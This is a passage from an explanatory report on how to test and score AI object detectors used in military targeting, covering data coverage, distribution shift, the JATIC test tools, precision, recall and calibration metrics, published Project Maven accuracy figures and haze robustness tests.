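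A detector also needs negative examples, which are images without the target. Pierson writes that they often matter as much as positive ones. DataEval treats an image without bounding boxes as almost always a processing error unless the team included it on purpose. If a team doesn't mark its deliberate negatives, someone may delete them by mistake when cleaning the data.

The most useful negatives show look-alike objects, such as excavators, fuel tankers and irrigation rigs. If annotators give these their own labels, testers can count how often each type causes a false positive. A program should not accept a low false positive rate from a test set with no look-alikes. Someone who knows what people drive and build in the area has to identify any missing look-alikes, because software cannot.

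Even when classes are balanced, a model can learn the setting instead of the object if a class always appears in the same setting. If every launcher picture dates from winter and every truck picture from summer, a model could label them all correctly by detecting snow. DataEval measures such links with normalised mutual information, which is 0 when the season gives no information about the class and 1 when it determines the class completely. Testers should calculate it for each class as well as for the whole set, because a rare class photographed only at dawn may barely affect the overall figure. A program should stop if a high value results from how the images were collected and the link won't hold in use. The measure covers only recorded facts, so it can't detect a link with season if nobody kept the dates.

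### Coverage of operating conditions

The simplest coverage check is a table of the conditions in which the military plans to use the model. Four types of terrain, four seasons, three sensors and three viewing angles make 144 combinations. One of DataEval's statistical tests needs at least five samples in each combination of condition and class to be reliable. Meeting that minimum in all 144 would require 720 launcher images, which few programs are likely to have.

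A program therefore has to decide which combinations of targets and conditions matter. If the data has no images of a combination the military expects to meet, such as launchers in snow seen at a low angle, the program should either withhold approval for that use until someone collects them or approve the model with a written limit that excludes those conditions.

Software can also look for gaps in coverage by using embeddings to find images with few close neighbours. One of DataEval's two coverage methods always flags a fixed percentage of the images, the most isolated ones. If a report based on that method gives 5 per cent of the images as "uncovered", the figure is the setting that the analyst chose. The number of images is also a poor guide to coverage. DataEval notes that 100,000 images from one afternoon at one place may cover far less than 5,000 deliberately collected across varied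 conditions.

Embedding methods are also poor at identifying conditions that are missing altogether. DataEval gives the example of a set of vehicle images from urban, suburban and rural areas, all taken in daylight with the same sensor. The coverage check might find no gaps between these images. A further measure, completeness, would show that they vary in only a few ways, but a person would still have to notice that none were taken at night.

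### Shift between stored and incoming data

Even a well-covered collection ages. Testers can compare stored images with incoming ones using the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which DataEval's *Distribution Shift* treats as the standard baseline. It takes one measured property, such as brightness, and finds the largest gap between the two sets:

*D* = max over *x* of |*F*new(*x*) − *F*stored(*x*)|

*F*(*x*) is the share of images whose brightness is at or below *x*. If 10 per cent of the stored images but 45 per cent of the incoming ones fall below a certain brightness, *D* is at least 0.35. With 200 images in each set, any *D* above about 0.14 is significant at the usual 5 per cent level, so the test would detect a shift.

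With 20,000 images in each set, however, a *D* of about 0.014 is enough for statistical significance. A busy headquarters could therefore get alarms about changes too small to affect the detector. The size of the shift matters more than its statistical significance. DataEval can also measure the shift by training a second model to tell stored images from incoming ones. A score near 0.5 means that the model can't tell them apart, and a score near 1 means that it almost always can. If the score is near 1 before fielding, the program should stop and test the detector on newly labelled incoming images, because the detector's existing test score describes different imagery. If the score is near 1 after fielding, the program should investigate before deciding whether to retrain.

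Testing one property at a time can miss a change in how properties combine, and testing a whole batch can miss a few unusual images. Some tools monitor the detector's confidence and raise an alarm when it falls. Harmless changes in lighting don't set off the alarm, but neither do errors the detector makes with high confidence.

None of these methods detects when the correct label changes but the image doesn't, as when a barracks becomes a school. Only new ground truth would reveal that. Shift tests also don't measure how much accuracy the detector has lost. Measuring the loss requires labelled images from the new conditions.

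### MAITE, DataEval and checkmaite

DataEval is part of the Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC), the CDAO's program of shared test software. According to DataEval's *Where to Go Next*, the program aims to provide a set of tools that work together through a standard interface.

That interface is MAITE (Modular AI Trustworthy Engineering). Without it, testers have to write conversion code each time they run one supplier's model on another's data. MAITE defines standard forms for five components: models, data sets, the loaders that feed data to a model in batches, scoring measures and image alterations. Software can check before a run that a component has the required functions and data types.

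A format check can't confirm that the contents are right, since a box around the wrong vehicle can still have a valid format. The test software can also have faults. NRTK is a JATIC tool that alters images to imitate field conditions, and its *v1.0.4* release notes describe a fix for a bug in its MAITE data set code that could give images the wrong names. According to MAITE's documentation, there is also no standard yet for building a whole test sequence, and so no central way to record one. An auditor who wants to repeat a test still depends on the testers' notes.

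checkmaite runs the tools together, through either a graphical interface or code. According to OpenTeams' *Using JATIC tools*, it includes DataEval's checks for bias, feasibility, cleaning and shift, along with NRTK and a tool that shows which parts of an image influenced a model's answer. It can store results in a database, so testers can compare one version of a data set with the next.

The tools are at different stages. DataEval (2026) had reached version 1.1.0 in documentation dated 23 August 2026, up from 1.0.6 in April. OpenTeams' *checkmaite* lists version 0.2.0, a number typical of early software. MAITE began in May 2023 under another name, and its *Changelog* (2025) records release 0.7.3 in February 2025. CDAO's *Testing and Evaluation* lists JATIC among the office's resources for military programs.

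Anyone can inspect and run the software, but that doesn't show how widely targeting programs use it. The OpenTeams cleaning tutorial runs on four everyday photographs, and DataEval's introductory example uses a public collection of small pictures of animals and vehicles. Neither names a fielded targeting model whose data has passed the checks.

### Rare targets, classified imagery and similar vehicles

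When a target is rare, every image used for training leaves one fewer for testing. A team with images of 40 launchers might train on 30 and test on 10, and then a single miss would change recall by ten percentage points. DataEval can rank unlabelled images by how much they differ from the labelled ones, which helps a team decide what to label next. But the highest-ranked images may show a new type of launcher or may just be damaged, so a person still has to check them.

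Developers who can't see classified test images can't train on them, which reduces leakage, but they also can't look at a launcher the detector missed and work out why. Pierson writes that secrecy rules routinely keep developers from the data they need to retrain models as opponents adapt. The relevant images are also scattered across classification levels and organisations.

In July 2026 NIST, the American standards institute, announced a closed civilian testbed that the military could partly copy. It runs volunteers' models on data their developers haven't seen (NIST, 2026). Defense One (2026) reports that data providers must submit original data sets that aren't publicly available, and that the first evaluations were due to start that August. A military version could return error counts by terrain, sensor and time of day without releasing the images. A supplier could also send hashes of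 its training images into the classified network, where government testers could look for overlaps with the test images. The testers would need the necessary clearances, and they would have to be independent of the supplier because outsiders couldn't check their work.

US agencies have asked vendors for a broader evaluation system that would run on unclassified networks, classified clouds and computers with no outside connection, according to DefenseScoop. Such a system would make it easier to run the same test on all three, but developers would still lack access to the images.

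Distinguishing a T-72 from a T-90 raises the question of whether the data contain enough information at all. One way to find out is to train on increasing numbers of images and fit a curve to the results. DataEval uses a power law, which for an error rate can take the form

*e*(*n*) = *c* × *n*^(−*m*) + *e*₀

where *n* is the number of images, *c* and *m* describe how the error falls, and *e*₀ is the error that remains however many similar images the team adds. With *c* = 1, *m* = 0.3 and *e*₀ = 0.08, the error is about 21 per cent at 1,000 images, 14 per cent at 10,000 and 11 per cent at 100,000. A program that needs 5 per cent should stop buying more of the same pictures and look for sharper ones, a different sensor or a coarser label such as "tank". The estimate depends on the model and on the curve continuing as before, so it is weaker when a team has only a few small training runs to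 fit.

DataEval can also estimate upper and lower bounds on the lowest error that any classifier could achieve with a given embedding. If the lower bound exceeds the permitted error, that is good evidence that no classifier using that embedding can meet the requirement, though a better embedding might make it achievable. *Acting on Results* states that no classifier trained on the data will meet the requirement if the upper bound exceeds the permitted error. This claim is too strong, and is qualified elsewhere in the guide. If the upper bound is 12 per cent and the program allows 5 per cent, the lowest achievable error could still be 3 per cent.

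A T-72 with new armour or a camouflage net may differ from every T-72 in the collection. Pierson wants validation across sensors, conditions and time for identification precise enough for targeting. The test set therefore needs recent images of modified vehicles, labelled by someone who knew the vehicle type from evidence other than the image.

### Synthetic imagery as a partial remedy

When real images are scarce, developers can make artificial ones, for example by rendering a 3D model of a launcher onto a satellite photograph. They can choose the sun angle, the viewing angle and the paint, and they know the correct label because they placed the object.

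In *Synthetic Data and Hierarchical Object Detection in Overhead Imagery* (2021), Clement, Schoen and colleagues at Maxar, which sells satellite imagery, trained detectors with several kinds of synthetic images and tested them on real satellite images. Synthetic data often improved detection, particularly when combined with some real images. Synthetic images alone don't always match real ones, possibly because a rendered object stands out too clearly from its background. The team therefore used a second network to repaint the object so that it blended in. This often worked better than ordinary rendering when they had no real images of the target.

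They also split the task between two models. One found a broad class, such as boats, for which real images were plentiful, and the other picked out a narrow class within it, such as tugboats. When the only images of the narrow class were synthetic, the two models together beat a single detector in every case. The same approach might work for tanks, with real images of many types for the first model and rendered images of T-90s for the second, though tugboats probably differ more from other boats than a T-90 does from a T-72.

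The paper's clearest figure comes from earlier work it cites, in which images from a physics-based simulator raised a helicopter detector's recall from 30 to 60 per cent. That is a large gain, but the detector still missed four helicopters in ten, and recall does not measure false positives. The results also predate today's image generators, so they are better evidence that synthetic images can help than of how much they would help now.

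Synthetic images need the same data checks as real ones. If every launcher in the training set is rendered and every truck is real, the model can learn to recognise rendering instead of launchers. A team can detect this by recording whether each image is synthetic and measuring how strongly that predicts the class. Rendering launchers onto photographs of the test sites would leak test data into training, since the model would learn those backgrounds. Developers can also only render what they know about the target. If they don't know that an opponent has started hiding launchers inside civilian lorries, their renderings won't show it. Testers should therefore score the detector on real images, even when developers trained it mostly on synthetic ones.

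## Measuring how often a detector is wrong

To score a detector, testers run it on images whose contents they already know and compare the boxes it draws with the ground truth. The result depends heavily on how closely a box must fit the target to count as correct and on how common the target is in the test images. Published percentages rarely come with either fact. The same detector can have a precision of 98 per cent on one set of vehicles and 31 per cent on another.

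### When a box counts as correct

Testers first need a rule for deciding whether a box has found an object. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), which compares the detector's box with the one an annotator drew:

IoU = area inside both boxes / area inside at least one of them

Two identical boxes have an IoU of 1, and two that don't overlap have an IoU of 0. A common rule accepts a detection if the label is right and the IoU is at least 0.5. Each object can match only one box, so a second box on the same tank is a false positive.

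Suppose the detector draws a square box of the right size but places it 4 pixels too far to the right. If the box is 100 pixels wide, it shares 96 columns with the annotator's box out of the 104 they cover together, so the IoU is 0.92. If the box is 10 pixels wide, the two share 6 columns out of 14, and the IoU is 0.43. The small box fails under the common rule and counts as two errors, a false positive where the detector drew the box and a false negative for the tank it should have covered.

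Many targets in satellite images are this small. *Analysis of Object Detection Models for Tiny Object in Satellite Imagery* (Kailas, Selvakumaran and colleagues, 2024) defines a tiny object as one that covers no more than 32 × 32 pixels. A tank 7 metres long and 3.6 metres wide covers about 23 × 12 pixels in an image with 30-centimetre pixels. Shifting its box 4 pixels along the narrow side gives an IoU of 0.5, so any larger shift turns a correct detection into two errors, a false alarm and a missed target. The paper also mentions a measure for small boxes that treats each box as a blurred spot and compares the two spots instead of counting shared pixels.

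How much a misplaced box matters depends on who or what uses it. Four pixels at that resolution are 1.2 metres on the ground, and an analyst looking at the screen would still see the tank. If software takes the target's coordinates from the centre of the box, testers should measure the error in metres directly. But under a looser overlap rule, a box labelled "launcher" but drawn around a truck in a crowded vehicle park may overlap the launcher beside it enough to count as correct. Testers should therefore set the rule before the test and report scores at more than one IoU threshold.

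### Precision, recall and the base rate

Matching the boxes leaves testers with counts of true positives (TP), false positives (FP) and false negatives (FN), from which they calculate:

Precision = TP / (TP + FP)

Recall = TP / (TP + FN)

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Recall is the share of actual targets that the detector found. F1 combines precision and recall into a score that stays close to the lower of the two. A detector with a precision of 1.0 and a recall of 0.1 has an F1 of 0.18, whereas the ordinary average is 0.55.

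*Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems* (Seif, Sonanis and colleagues, 2024) lists another common measure, accuracy, the share of all predictions that are correct. Accuracy is almost useless for rare targets. If 100 of the 10,000 vehicles in a district are missile launchers, a model that never labels anything as a launcher is right about 9,900 vehicles and has an accuracy of 99 per cent.

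In this district of 100 launchers and 9,900 other vehicles, a detector that finds 90 per cent of the launchers and wrongly labels 2 per cent of the other vehicles as launchers would make 90 true detections and 198 false ones. Its precision would be 90 / 288, or 31 per cent, so more than two out of three detections would be wrong. On a test set of 5,000 launchers and 5,000 other vehicles, the same detector would make 4,500 true detections and 100 false ones, for a precision of 98 per cent.

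The general formula is

precision = *r* × *π* / (*r* × *π* + *f* × (1 − *π*))

where *π* is the base rate (the share of vehicles that are launchers), *r* is recall and *f* is the false positive rate. Testers can measure *r* and *f* on a test set with plenty of launchers and then calculate the precision to expect in a real district, provided the vehicles there resemble those in the test. They also need an estimate of the base rate, which has to come from intelligence staff and may be badly wrong. If the district has 10 launchers instead of 100, precision falls to about 4 per cent.

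Changing the threshold score also changes precision. The detector above might perform like this in the district at three settings:

| Threshold | Launchers found, of 100 | False detections | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 97 | 594 | 14% | 97% | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 90 | 198 | 31% | 90% | 0.46 |
| 0.8 | 70 | 30 | 70% | 70% | 0.70 |

F1 is highest at 0.8, where the detector misses 30 launchers. A headquarters with enough analysts to check 288 boxes might reasonably prefer 0.5, especially if the launchers threaten its own troops. F1 doesn't depend on how many boxes the analysts can check or what a missed launcher might do.

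### Average precision

Researchers often want to compare detectors without choosing a threshold, and for that they use average precision (AP). They rank all the detections for one class from the highest score to the lowest, go down the list, and note precision and recall after each one:

AP = Σ (*R*ₖ − *R*ₖ₋₁) × *P*ₖ

*P*ₖ and *R*ₖ are precision and recall after the first *k* detections. Suppose a test set contains four launchers. In order of score, the detector's first two detections are launchers, the third is a fuel tanker and the fourth is another launcher. It misses the remaining launcher. Recall rises by 0.25 with each launcher found, and precision at those points is 1, 1 and 0.75, so AP is 0.25 × (1 + 1 + 0.75), or about 0.69. Some software smooths the precision-recall curve first, which can change the result slightly.

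Mean average precision (mAP) is the average of AP over all classes, and some benchmarks also average it over several IoU thresholds. It is convenient for ranking models in a research paper but a poor basis for deciding whether to field one. If nine classes have an AP of 0.92 and a tenth, "launcher", has 0.40, mAP is still 0.87. Kailas and colleagues add that large objects in a data set can skew mAP, which matters if the military cares mainly about small ones. AP also depends on the base rate, because precision does.

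Analysts will see the detector's output at one threshold, so a program needs precision and recall measured at that threshold. Testers should choose the threshold using images outside the test set, since choosing it on the test set would tune the detector to that set.

### False alarms by area and by time

The 2 per cent false positive rate in the launcher example applies to vehicles. A detector searching open ground can also draw a box on a rock, a shed or a shadow, and nobody can count all the places where it correctly drew nothing. For wide-area searches testers therefore use

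false alarm rate = FP / area searched in square kilometres

At a rate of 0.02 false boxes per square kilometre, a detector would produce 1,000 false boxes each time the satellites cover a province of 50,000 square kilometres. One analyst, spending two minutes on each box, would take about 33 hours to check them. The rate varies with what else is on the ground, though not with the number of launchers. Adding a few thousand square kilometres of empty desert to the test area would lower the rate without improving the detector, so testers should report it separately for each type of terrain.

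For video, the equivalent measure is false alarms per hour. Testers also have to decide whether to score frames or objects. Manson told Hendrix (2026), in the interview *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that Maven's first algorithms assessed each frame separately, so boxes flickered on and off when the detector found an object in one frame and lost it in the next. Analysts found this distracting and soon stopped using the software. At 30 frames a second, a detector with a recall of 80 per cent per frame misses an average of six frames every second. If the misses are scattered, the box flickers. If they come together, a truck may go unmarked for 12 seconds of every minute, perhaps while it passes under trees. Recall per frame is the same in both cases, so testers also need to measure how long the detector follows each object without a break.

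### Calibration error

A detector can find most targets and still attach misleading scores to them. To measure calibration, testers group detections by confidence score and compare each group's average score with the share that were correct. Suppose a test produces 1,000 detections:

| Confidence score | Detections | Average score | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 to 0.70 | 300 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
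| 0.70 to 0.90 | 300 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 0.90 to 1.00 | 400 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.10 |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of detections in each group:

ECE = Σ (*n*ᵢ / *N*) × |*a*ᵢ − *s*ᵢ|

where *n*ᵢ is the number of detections in a group, *N* is the total, *a*ᵢ is the share correct and *s*ᵢ is the average score. Here it is 0.13. The tank at the edge of the wood, with its score of 0.83, falls in the middle group, where only 60 per cent of detections were correct. Kuntz, in *Artificial Intelligence and War*, includes the user's interpretation of a result among the sources of algorithm error, and an analyst who reads this 0.83 as an 83 per cent chance would be making an error of that kind.

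ECE depends on how testers group detections by confidence, and overconfidence can cancel out underconfidence within a group. Testers should calculate it for each class, since good calibration on thousands of trucks can hide bad calibration on a few launchers. ECE also leaves out targets that the detector didn't box.

Developers can often improve calibration after training by fitting a curve that converts raw scores into observed shares of correct detections, but the correction holds only while the mix of objects stays similar. Suppose a score of 0.83 is perfectly calibrated on a test set in which half the vehicles are launchers, so the odds that such a detection is right are almost 5 to 1. In the district where only 1 vehicle in 100 is a launcher, the odds are 99 times lower, or about 1 to 20, even if the launchers and the other vehicles look exactly as they did in the test. The chance that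 the box marks a launcher is then about 5 per cent, although the screen still displays 0.83.

### What an error-free test can prove

Testers sometimes report that a detector made no mistakes on a set of look-alike objects. How reassuring this is depends on the number of images. If the true error rate is *p* and the images are independent, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* images is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest error rate that is still plausible at 95 per cent confidence is the one that makes this chance 5 per cent:

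*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3 / *n*

With 300 images the limit is about 1 per cent. The true rate may be much lower, but the test can't show that. In the district with 9,900 other vehicles, a rate of 1 per cent would produce 99 false detections, more than the 90 correct ones. A program that needs an error rate below 1 in 1,000 has to test about 3,000 independent images without an error.

The word "independent" is important because frames from one video resemble each other. If the detector correctly ignores an excavator in one frame, it will probably ignore it in the next. Statisticians adjust for this by calculating an effective number of images:

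*n*(effective) = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*)

Here *m* is the number of frames from each video and *ρ* is the correlation between results within a video. The correlation is 0 if the frames behave like separate images and 1 if the detector gets all the frames of a video right or all of them wrong. If the 300 images are 30 frames from each of 10 videos and *ρ* is 0.5, the divisor is 15.5. The 300 frames are then equivalent to about 19 independent images, and the limit on the error rate rises from 1 per cent to about 14 per cent.

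Taking more frames from the same videos barely helps. With *ρ* at 0.5, 10 videos can never give more information than 20 independent images, even if the testers use every frame. They would need about 155 videos with 30 frames each, or 300 with one frame each, to get the limit back to 1 per cent. They can't estimate *ρ* from a test without errors, because there is no variation to measure, so they have to take it from earlier tests or assume a cautious value. If they assume *ρ* is 1, the limit for 10 videos is 26 per cent.

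Small samples limit claims about recall in the same way. A detector that finds 9 out of 10 launchers has a measured recall of 90 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 56 per cent to nearly 100. Finding 90 out of 100 narrows the interval to between 82 and 95 per cent. All these limits apply only to the version tested. Seif and colleagues point out that several sources of randomness in training, including the model's starting values and the order of the images, make results hard to reproduce. Retraining on the same data can therefore produce a detector with a somewhat different error rate.

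### Errors that an average hides

The 2 per cent false positive rate in the launcher example is an average across all other vehicles. If 495 of those 9,900 vehicles are fuel tankers, the detector could mislabel 40 per cent of the tankers and no other vehicles, and the overall rate would still be 2 per cent. A commander near a fuel depot would see far more false launchers than expected from the average, and a strike on one of them could kill the driver and set fire to whatever is nearby.

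A confusion matrix shows such patterns. It is a table with a row for each true class and a column for each label the detector can give, and each cell counts how often that combination occurred. A matrix for a detector also needs an extra column for objects it missed and an extra row for boxes it drew on empty ground. To weight the matrix by consequence, testers multiply the count in each cell by the cost of that error:

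average cost = (1 / *N*) × Σ *c*ᵢⱼ × *n*ᵢⱼ

where *n*ᵢⱼ is the number of objects of class *i* that the detector labelled *j*, *c*ᵢⱼ is the cost of that mistake and *N* is the number of objects. Correct labels cost nothing. Suppose two detectors each make 50 errors on the same 1,000 vehicles, so both have an accuracy of 95 per cent:

| Error | Detector A | Detector B | Cost of each error |
|---|---|---|---|
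| One military type labelled as another | 20 | 15 | 1 |
| Military vehicle labelled as civilian | 25 | 5 | 10 |
| Civilian vehicle labelled as military | 5 | 30 | 50 |
| All errors | 50 | 50 | |
| Total cost | 520 | 1,565 | |

With these costs, Detector B's errors are three times as serious as Detector A's. The costs are invented, and commanders and their legal advisers should set real ones as a matter of policy before they see any results. They might also set different costs for different places. Manson told Hendrix that people had always described war at sea to her as different from war in a city, because an attack that misses at sea hits water. If a navy set the cost of overlooking a warship at 20 and the cost of marking a civilian vessel at 5, and the detectors made the same errors on ships as before, Detector A's total would be 545 and Detector B's 265, reversing their ranking.

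*Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) discusses the reasoning behind this higher tolerance for error. Commanders would declare a section of sea a war zone, civilian ships would have time to leave, and whatever remained would probably be hostile. This argument is mostly about the base rate of civilian ships. The harm from hitting one would be the same, since a ship that stayed behind would have as many people on board as before. Testers should keep the base rate separate from the harm, because the base rate can change within hours if a ferry enters the zone. Manson also mentions the risk to a navy's own vessels, so the matrix needs a separate row for friendly ships.

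Testers should always publish the matrix of counts beside the weighted total, so that anyone who disagrees with the weights can recalculate it. The counts also show how little evidence there may be about the most serious errors. Detector A marked 5 civilian vehicles as military, but a repeat of the test on new vehicles could easily produce 2 or 10. With a weight of 50 for each error, that would lower the total by 150 or raise it by 250.

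### Published figures for Maven

The earliest public figures for Maven date from December 2017, when analysts began using its algorithms on video from ScanEagle, a small drone. Government Executive's *The Pentagon’s New Artificial Intelligence Is Already Hunting Terrorists* (2017) reports that, after a few days, the software correctly identified people, cars and types of building about 60 per cent of the time. This rose to about 80 per cent just over a week into the trial, after six updates.

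The article doesn't give separate figures for missed objects and false boxes, or state how many objects the team counted. It explains that the updates were necessary because the team had trained the algorithms on archived video from other places, and the new location had more scrub, fewer buildings and unfamiliar animals. The 80 per cent figure therefore applies to software that engineers had just adjusted to one area. If they measured the improvement on footage similar to the footage used for the updates, the figure may also be too high for new footage from the same area.

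Manson's 2026 book gives a less favourable account of the early deployments. According to Kraus's review of the book, *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (2026), special operators in Somalia first disconnected the software as useless. They later found that it could sometimes help, although more than half of its detections were wrong. The two accounts may describe different periods or places, but both could be true of the same software. If a detector finds 80 of 100 objects and draws 90 false boxes, its recall is 80 per cent and its precision is 47 per cent. Manson's remark to Hendrix that the early algorithms were "picking up everything" fits that explanation.

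The best-known comparison between Maven and human analysts comes from Bloomberg's 2024 reporting. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, which summarises that reporting, says Maven correctly identified objects about 60 per cent of the time in tests, compared with 84 per cent for analysts working with the XVIII Airborne Corps. The Brennan Center's *The Military’s Use of AI, Explained* (2026) gives what appears to be the same 60 per cent figure, but for identifying a tank in good weather, and says the rate fell to 30 per cent in snow. Because the two sources describe the test differently, it is unclear whether the 60 per cent covers objects in general or only tanks in good weather.

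Neither summary gives the number of images, the time the analysts had for each one or the number of false detections by the analysts or the algorithm. The gap between 60 and 84 per cent could easily be chance if each was tested on 20 objects, but with 200 it would be very strong evidence of a real difference. If the analysts could study each image for several minutes, their 84 per cent would not show how they perform when they have 72 seconds for a recommendation. People on the project were also unsure how to make the comparison. Manson told The Wire China that they had no human baseline when they tried to work out how accurate an algorithm was. They also argued that the comparison was unfair, because an algorithm can search far more territory than any person and pass what it finds to someone who checks it. That is a good reason to search with a detector, but it doesn't make the detector's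 individual labels more reliable.

Manson's interview also gives figures for unfamiliar places. When the military used the algorithms in the Philippines, accuracy fell to 30 per cent or lower. In Ukraine, detection scores dropped to between 10 and 30 per cent, and the software could not recognise objects in snow or tell an intact tank from one whose turret had been blown off. The scores recovered after suppliers retrained the models on new satellite images, but she does not say by how much. These percentages have the same gaps as the older ones, because she defines neither "accuracy" nor "detection score". Still, a change in scoring alone is unlikely to explain such a large drop.

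The models behind these figures are at least two years old, and suppliers have since retrained and replaced them, so 60 per cent can't be taken as a measure of Maven's current performance. Newer information mostly lacks numbers. Manson told The Wire China that the military has collected a very large amount of imagery of Chinese vessels since 2023, and that officials have shown the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff an algorithm recognising a Chinese destroyer. She added that accuracy at sea was still "not where anyone would want it to be". A successful demonstration does not measure how often a detector fails.

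Official statements focus on speed. Frank Whitworth, then director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, claimed in 2025 that the time between an object's appearance and its detection as a potential target had fallen by 80 per cent, according to Defense One (2025). He credited this partly to more accurate models but gave no error rate in the remarks Defense One reported. The agency's web page *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* describes Maven as distinguishing objects from non-objects "with high accuracy", which is a much easier task than distinguishing a launcher from a fuel tanker. CSIS states that the Maven Smart System can speed up targeting decisions without any loss of rigour or quality of judgement, but it gives several figures for speed and none for quality. No public source appears to give precision and recall for the models that American forces used in 2026. If the Pentagon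 has measured them, the results are probably classified.

### The 85 per cent requirement

The military's requirements for suppliers are another source of numbers. In September 2025, UxSAI, an American program for unmanned vehicles, invited companies to offer detectors for use at sea. Its notice, *Computer Vision (CV) Inference Engine and Model Training for Unmanned Systems*, states that computer vision "rarely performs as intended" and asks for precision, recall and F1 scores above 85 per cent. These scores are targets for suppliers in a program separate from Maven, so they are not evidence of how well any fielded detector performs.

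The F1 requirement adds nothing, because F1 always lies between precision and recall. The larger problem is that the notice doesn't specify an IoU threshold, the size of the objects or how common each class should be in the test. If a supplier tests on equal numbers of warships and civilian vessels, its detector could reach 85 per cent precision and recall while marking 15 per cent of the civilian vessels as warships. In waters with 100 warships among 10,000 vessels, the same detector would make 85 correct detections and 1,485 false ones, a precision of about 5 per cent. To reach 85 per cent precision there with the same recall, it could mark only about 0.15 per cent of civilian vessels as warships. The requirement therefore allows false positive rates that differ by a factor of 100, depending on the test set.

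UxSAI also asks suppliers to report the "confidence levels achieved" by their models. High confidence scores are easy to produce and are not evidence of accuracy. Asking for the calibration error for each class would have been more useful.

The program's plan for its own tests is better. It intends to evaluate selected suppliers' models independently and compare them on measures including precision-recall curves, missed detections, false alarm rates and confusion matrices. For video it lists track splitting, where software breaks one vessel's path into several, and track confusion, which presumably covers mixing up two vessels. With those results the program could replace the single 85 per cent figure with limits for each kind of error. It might, for example, require a recall of at least 85 per cent for warships more than 20 pixels long and no more than one false alarm per 100 square kilometres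 in a busy fishing ground, at a threshold fixed in advance and with 95 per cent confidence in both figures. A supplier would find such a requirement much harder to meet by choosing a convenient test set.

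## Testing under changed conditions and deception

Precision and recall describe a detector's performance on imagery like that in the test set. A detector that scores 85 per cent on clear summer photographs may score much lower in haze, with a different camera, or against an opponent who parks launchers under nets. Testers therefore also measure how quickly performance falls as conditions change. They call a model's ability to withstand changes in weather, terrain or equipment natural robustness, and its ability to withstand changes an opponent makes on purpose adversarial robustness.

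### Two early failures

Maven's team updated its software in response to this problem during its first deployment, in December 2017. Government Executive reports that the training video and the new location were both in the Middle East, so even a move within one region made updates necessary. Lieutenant General Shanahan concluded that engineers should expect to refine an algorithm during its first five days in any real location. A team could check for this weakness before deployment by leaving all the video from one area out of training and then testing the model on that video, but only if the archive includes an area that differs from the rest as much as the new location does.

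An Air Force experiment went much worse. Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, published in December 2021, relays Major General Daniel Simpson's account of it. An experimental target recogniser first had to find one surface-to-surface missile using a sensor with a slanting view. It then received data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost overhead. Simpson put its accuracy on the second set at "maybe about 25 percent", although its confidence was 90 per cent. Users relying on the confidence scores would have had no warning of the errors.

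Simpson blamed the training data, but his account doesn't show what was missing from it. The sensor, the viewing angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so any of them could have caused the fall in performance. To separate the causes, testers would need images in which only one of the three changes at a time. Simpson also didn't say how many images were used, and the article's only result for the original conditions is that the program performed well.

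### A robustness test, step by step

Collecting real images in every kind of weather is slow and expensive, so testers often alter the images they already have. The Natural Robustness Toolkit (NRTK), one of the CDAO's shared test tools, does this. It comes from Kitware, an American software company. According to Kitware's *AI Test, Evaluation, and Assurance*, the CDAO and DARPA (the Pentagon's research agency) have funded the company's work on such tools.

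The tester first chooses a condition that the military expects to encounter. Kitware's *Concepts of Robustness in Computer Vision* groups these conditions by whether they affect the scene, arise inside the camera (such as blur and electronic noise) or arise after recording (such as compression).

The next step is to simulate the condition. A standard formula for haze mixes light from the object with light scattered by the air:

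*I* = *J* × *t* + *A* × (1 − *t*), where *t* = e^(−*β* × *d*)

*J* is the brightness of a pixel in clear air, *A* is the brightness of the haze, *d* is the distance to the object, *β* is the density of the haze, and *t* is the share of the object's light that reaches the camera. The visibility given in weather reports is roughly 3.9 / *β*. A drone's camera 2 kilometres from a launcher therefore receives 46 per cent of the launcher's light when visibility is 10 kilometres, and 21 per cent when it is 5 kilometres.

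NRTK simulates different cameras using pyBSM, an open-source model of the physics of image formation. Kitware's *Sensor Noise and Resolution Effects Simulation Module* lists the settings a tester can change, including pixel spacing, noise from an overheated sensor, noise from the sensor's electronics, and the camera's altitude and distance from the target.

The tester then applies the condition at increasing severity, runs the detector on each version of the images and plots the results. Suppose a program requires 85 per cent recall and 65 per cent precision, and a test on 100 launchers gives these figures:

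| Visibility | Light reaching the camera | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear air | Nearly 100% | 93% | 70% |
| 20 km | 68% | 91% | 70% |
| 10 km | 46% | 88% | 69% |
| 5 km | 21% | 64% | 66% |
| 3 km | 7% | 22% | 58% |

The detector stops meeting the recall requirement at a visibility between 10 and 5 kilometres. Testers can locate that point more precisely by adding visibility levels in between, but because those levels reuse the same 100 launchers, the estimate at each level remains just as uncertain. At 10 kilometres, the 95 per cent confidence interval for recall runs from about 80 to 94 per cent. A program that wanted 95 per cent confidence would need to test more launchers before approving flights at that visibility.

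Kitware also warns about cliffs in the curve, where a small change in conditions causes a sudden loss of performance, because a drone can cross one in a few minutes of flight. It advises programs to decide before the test how much loss they will accept. A program that decides afterwards can easily justify whatever loss it measured.

In *How to Stress-Test Your AI Models Without Collecting New Data*, RichardWebster and Veenhuis ran a small public detector on one drone photograph. It found 15 cars, five people, two trucks and a motorcycle. They then added haze in 30 steps. Mean average precision fell almost in a straight line and reached zero at a haze setting of about 2.5, though small and distant objects had disappeared by about 1.0. The setting has no unit, so a commander couldn't compare it with a weather forecast unless someone converted it to visibility.

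RichardWebster and Veenhuis attribute the early loss of distant objects partly to haze that thickens towards the horizon. But the code they print for the 30 steps gives the haze function no distances, so the function treats everything in the scene as equally far away. The distant objects may have disappeared first simply because they were small. When RichardWebster and Veenhuis simulated raindrops on the lens, the result depended on where the drops landed. They recommend repeating the test with several random arrangements, though they used only one.

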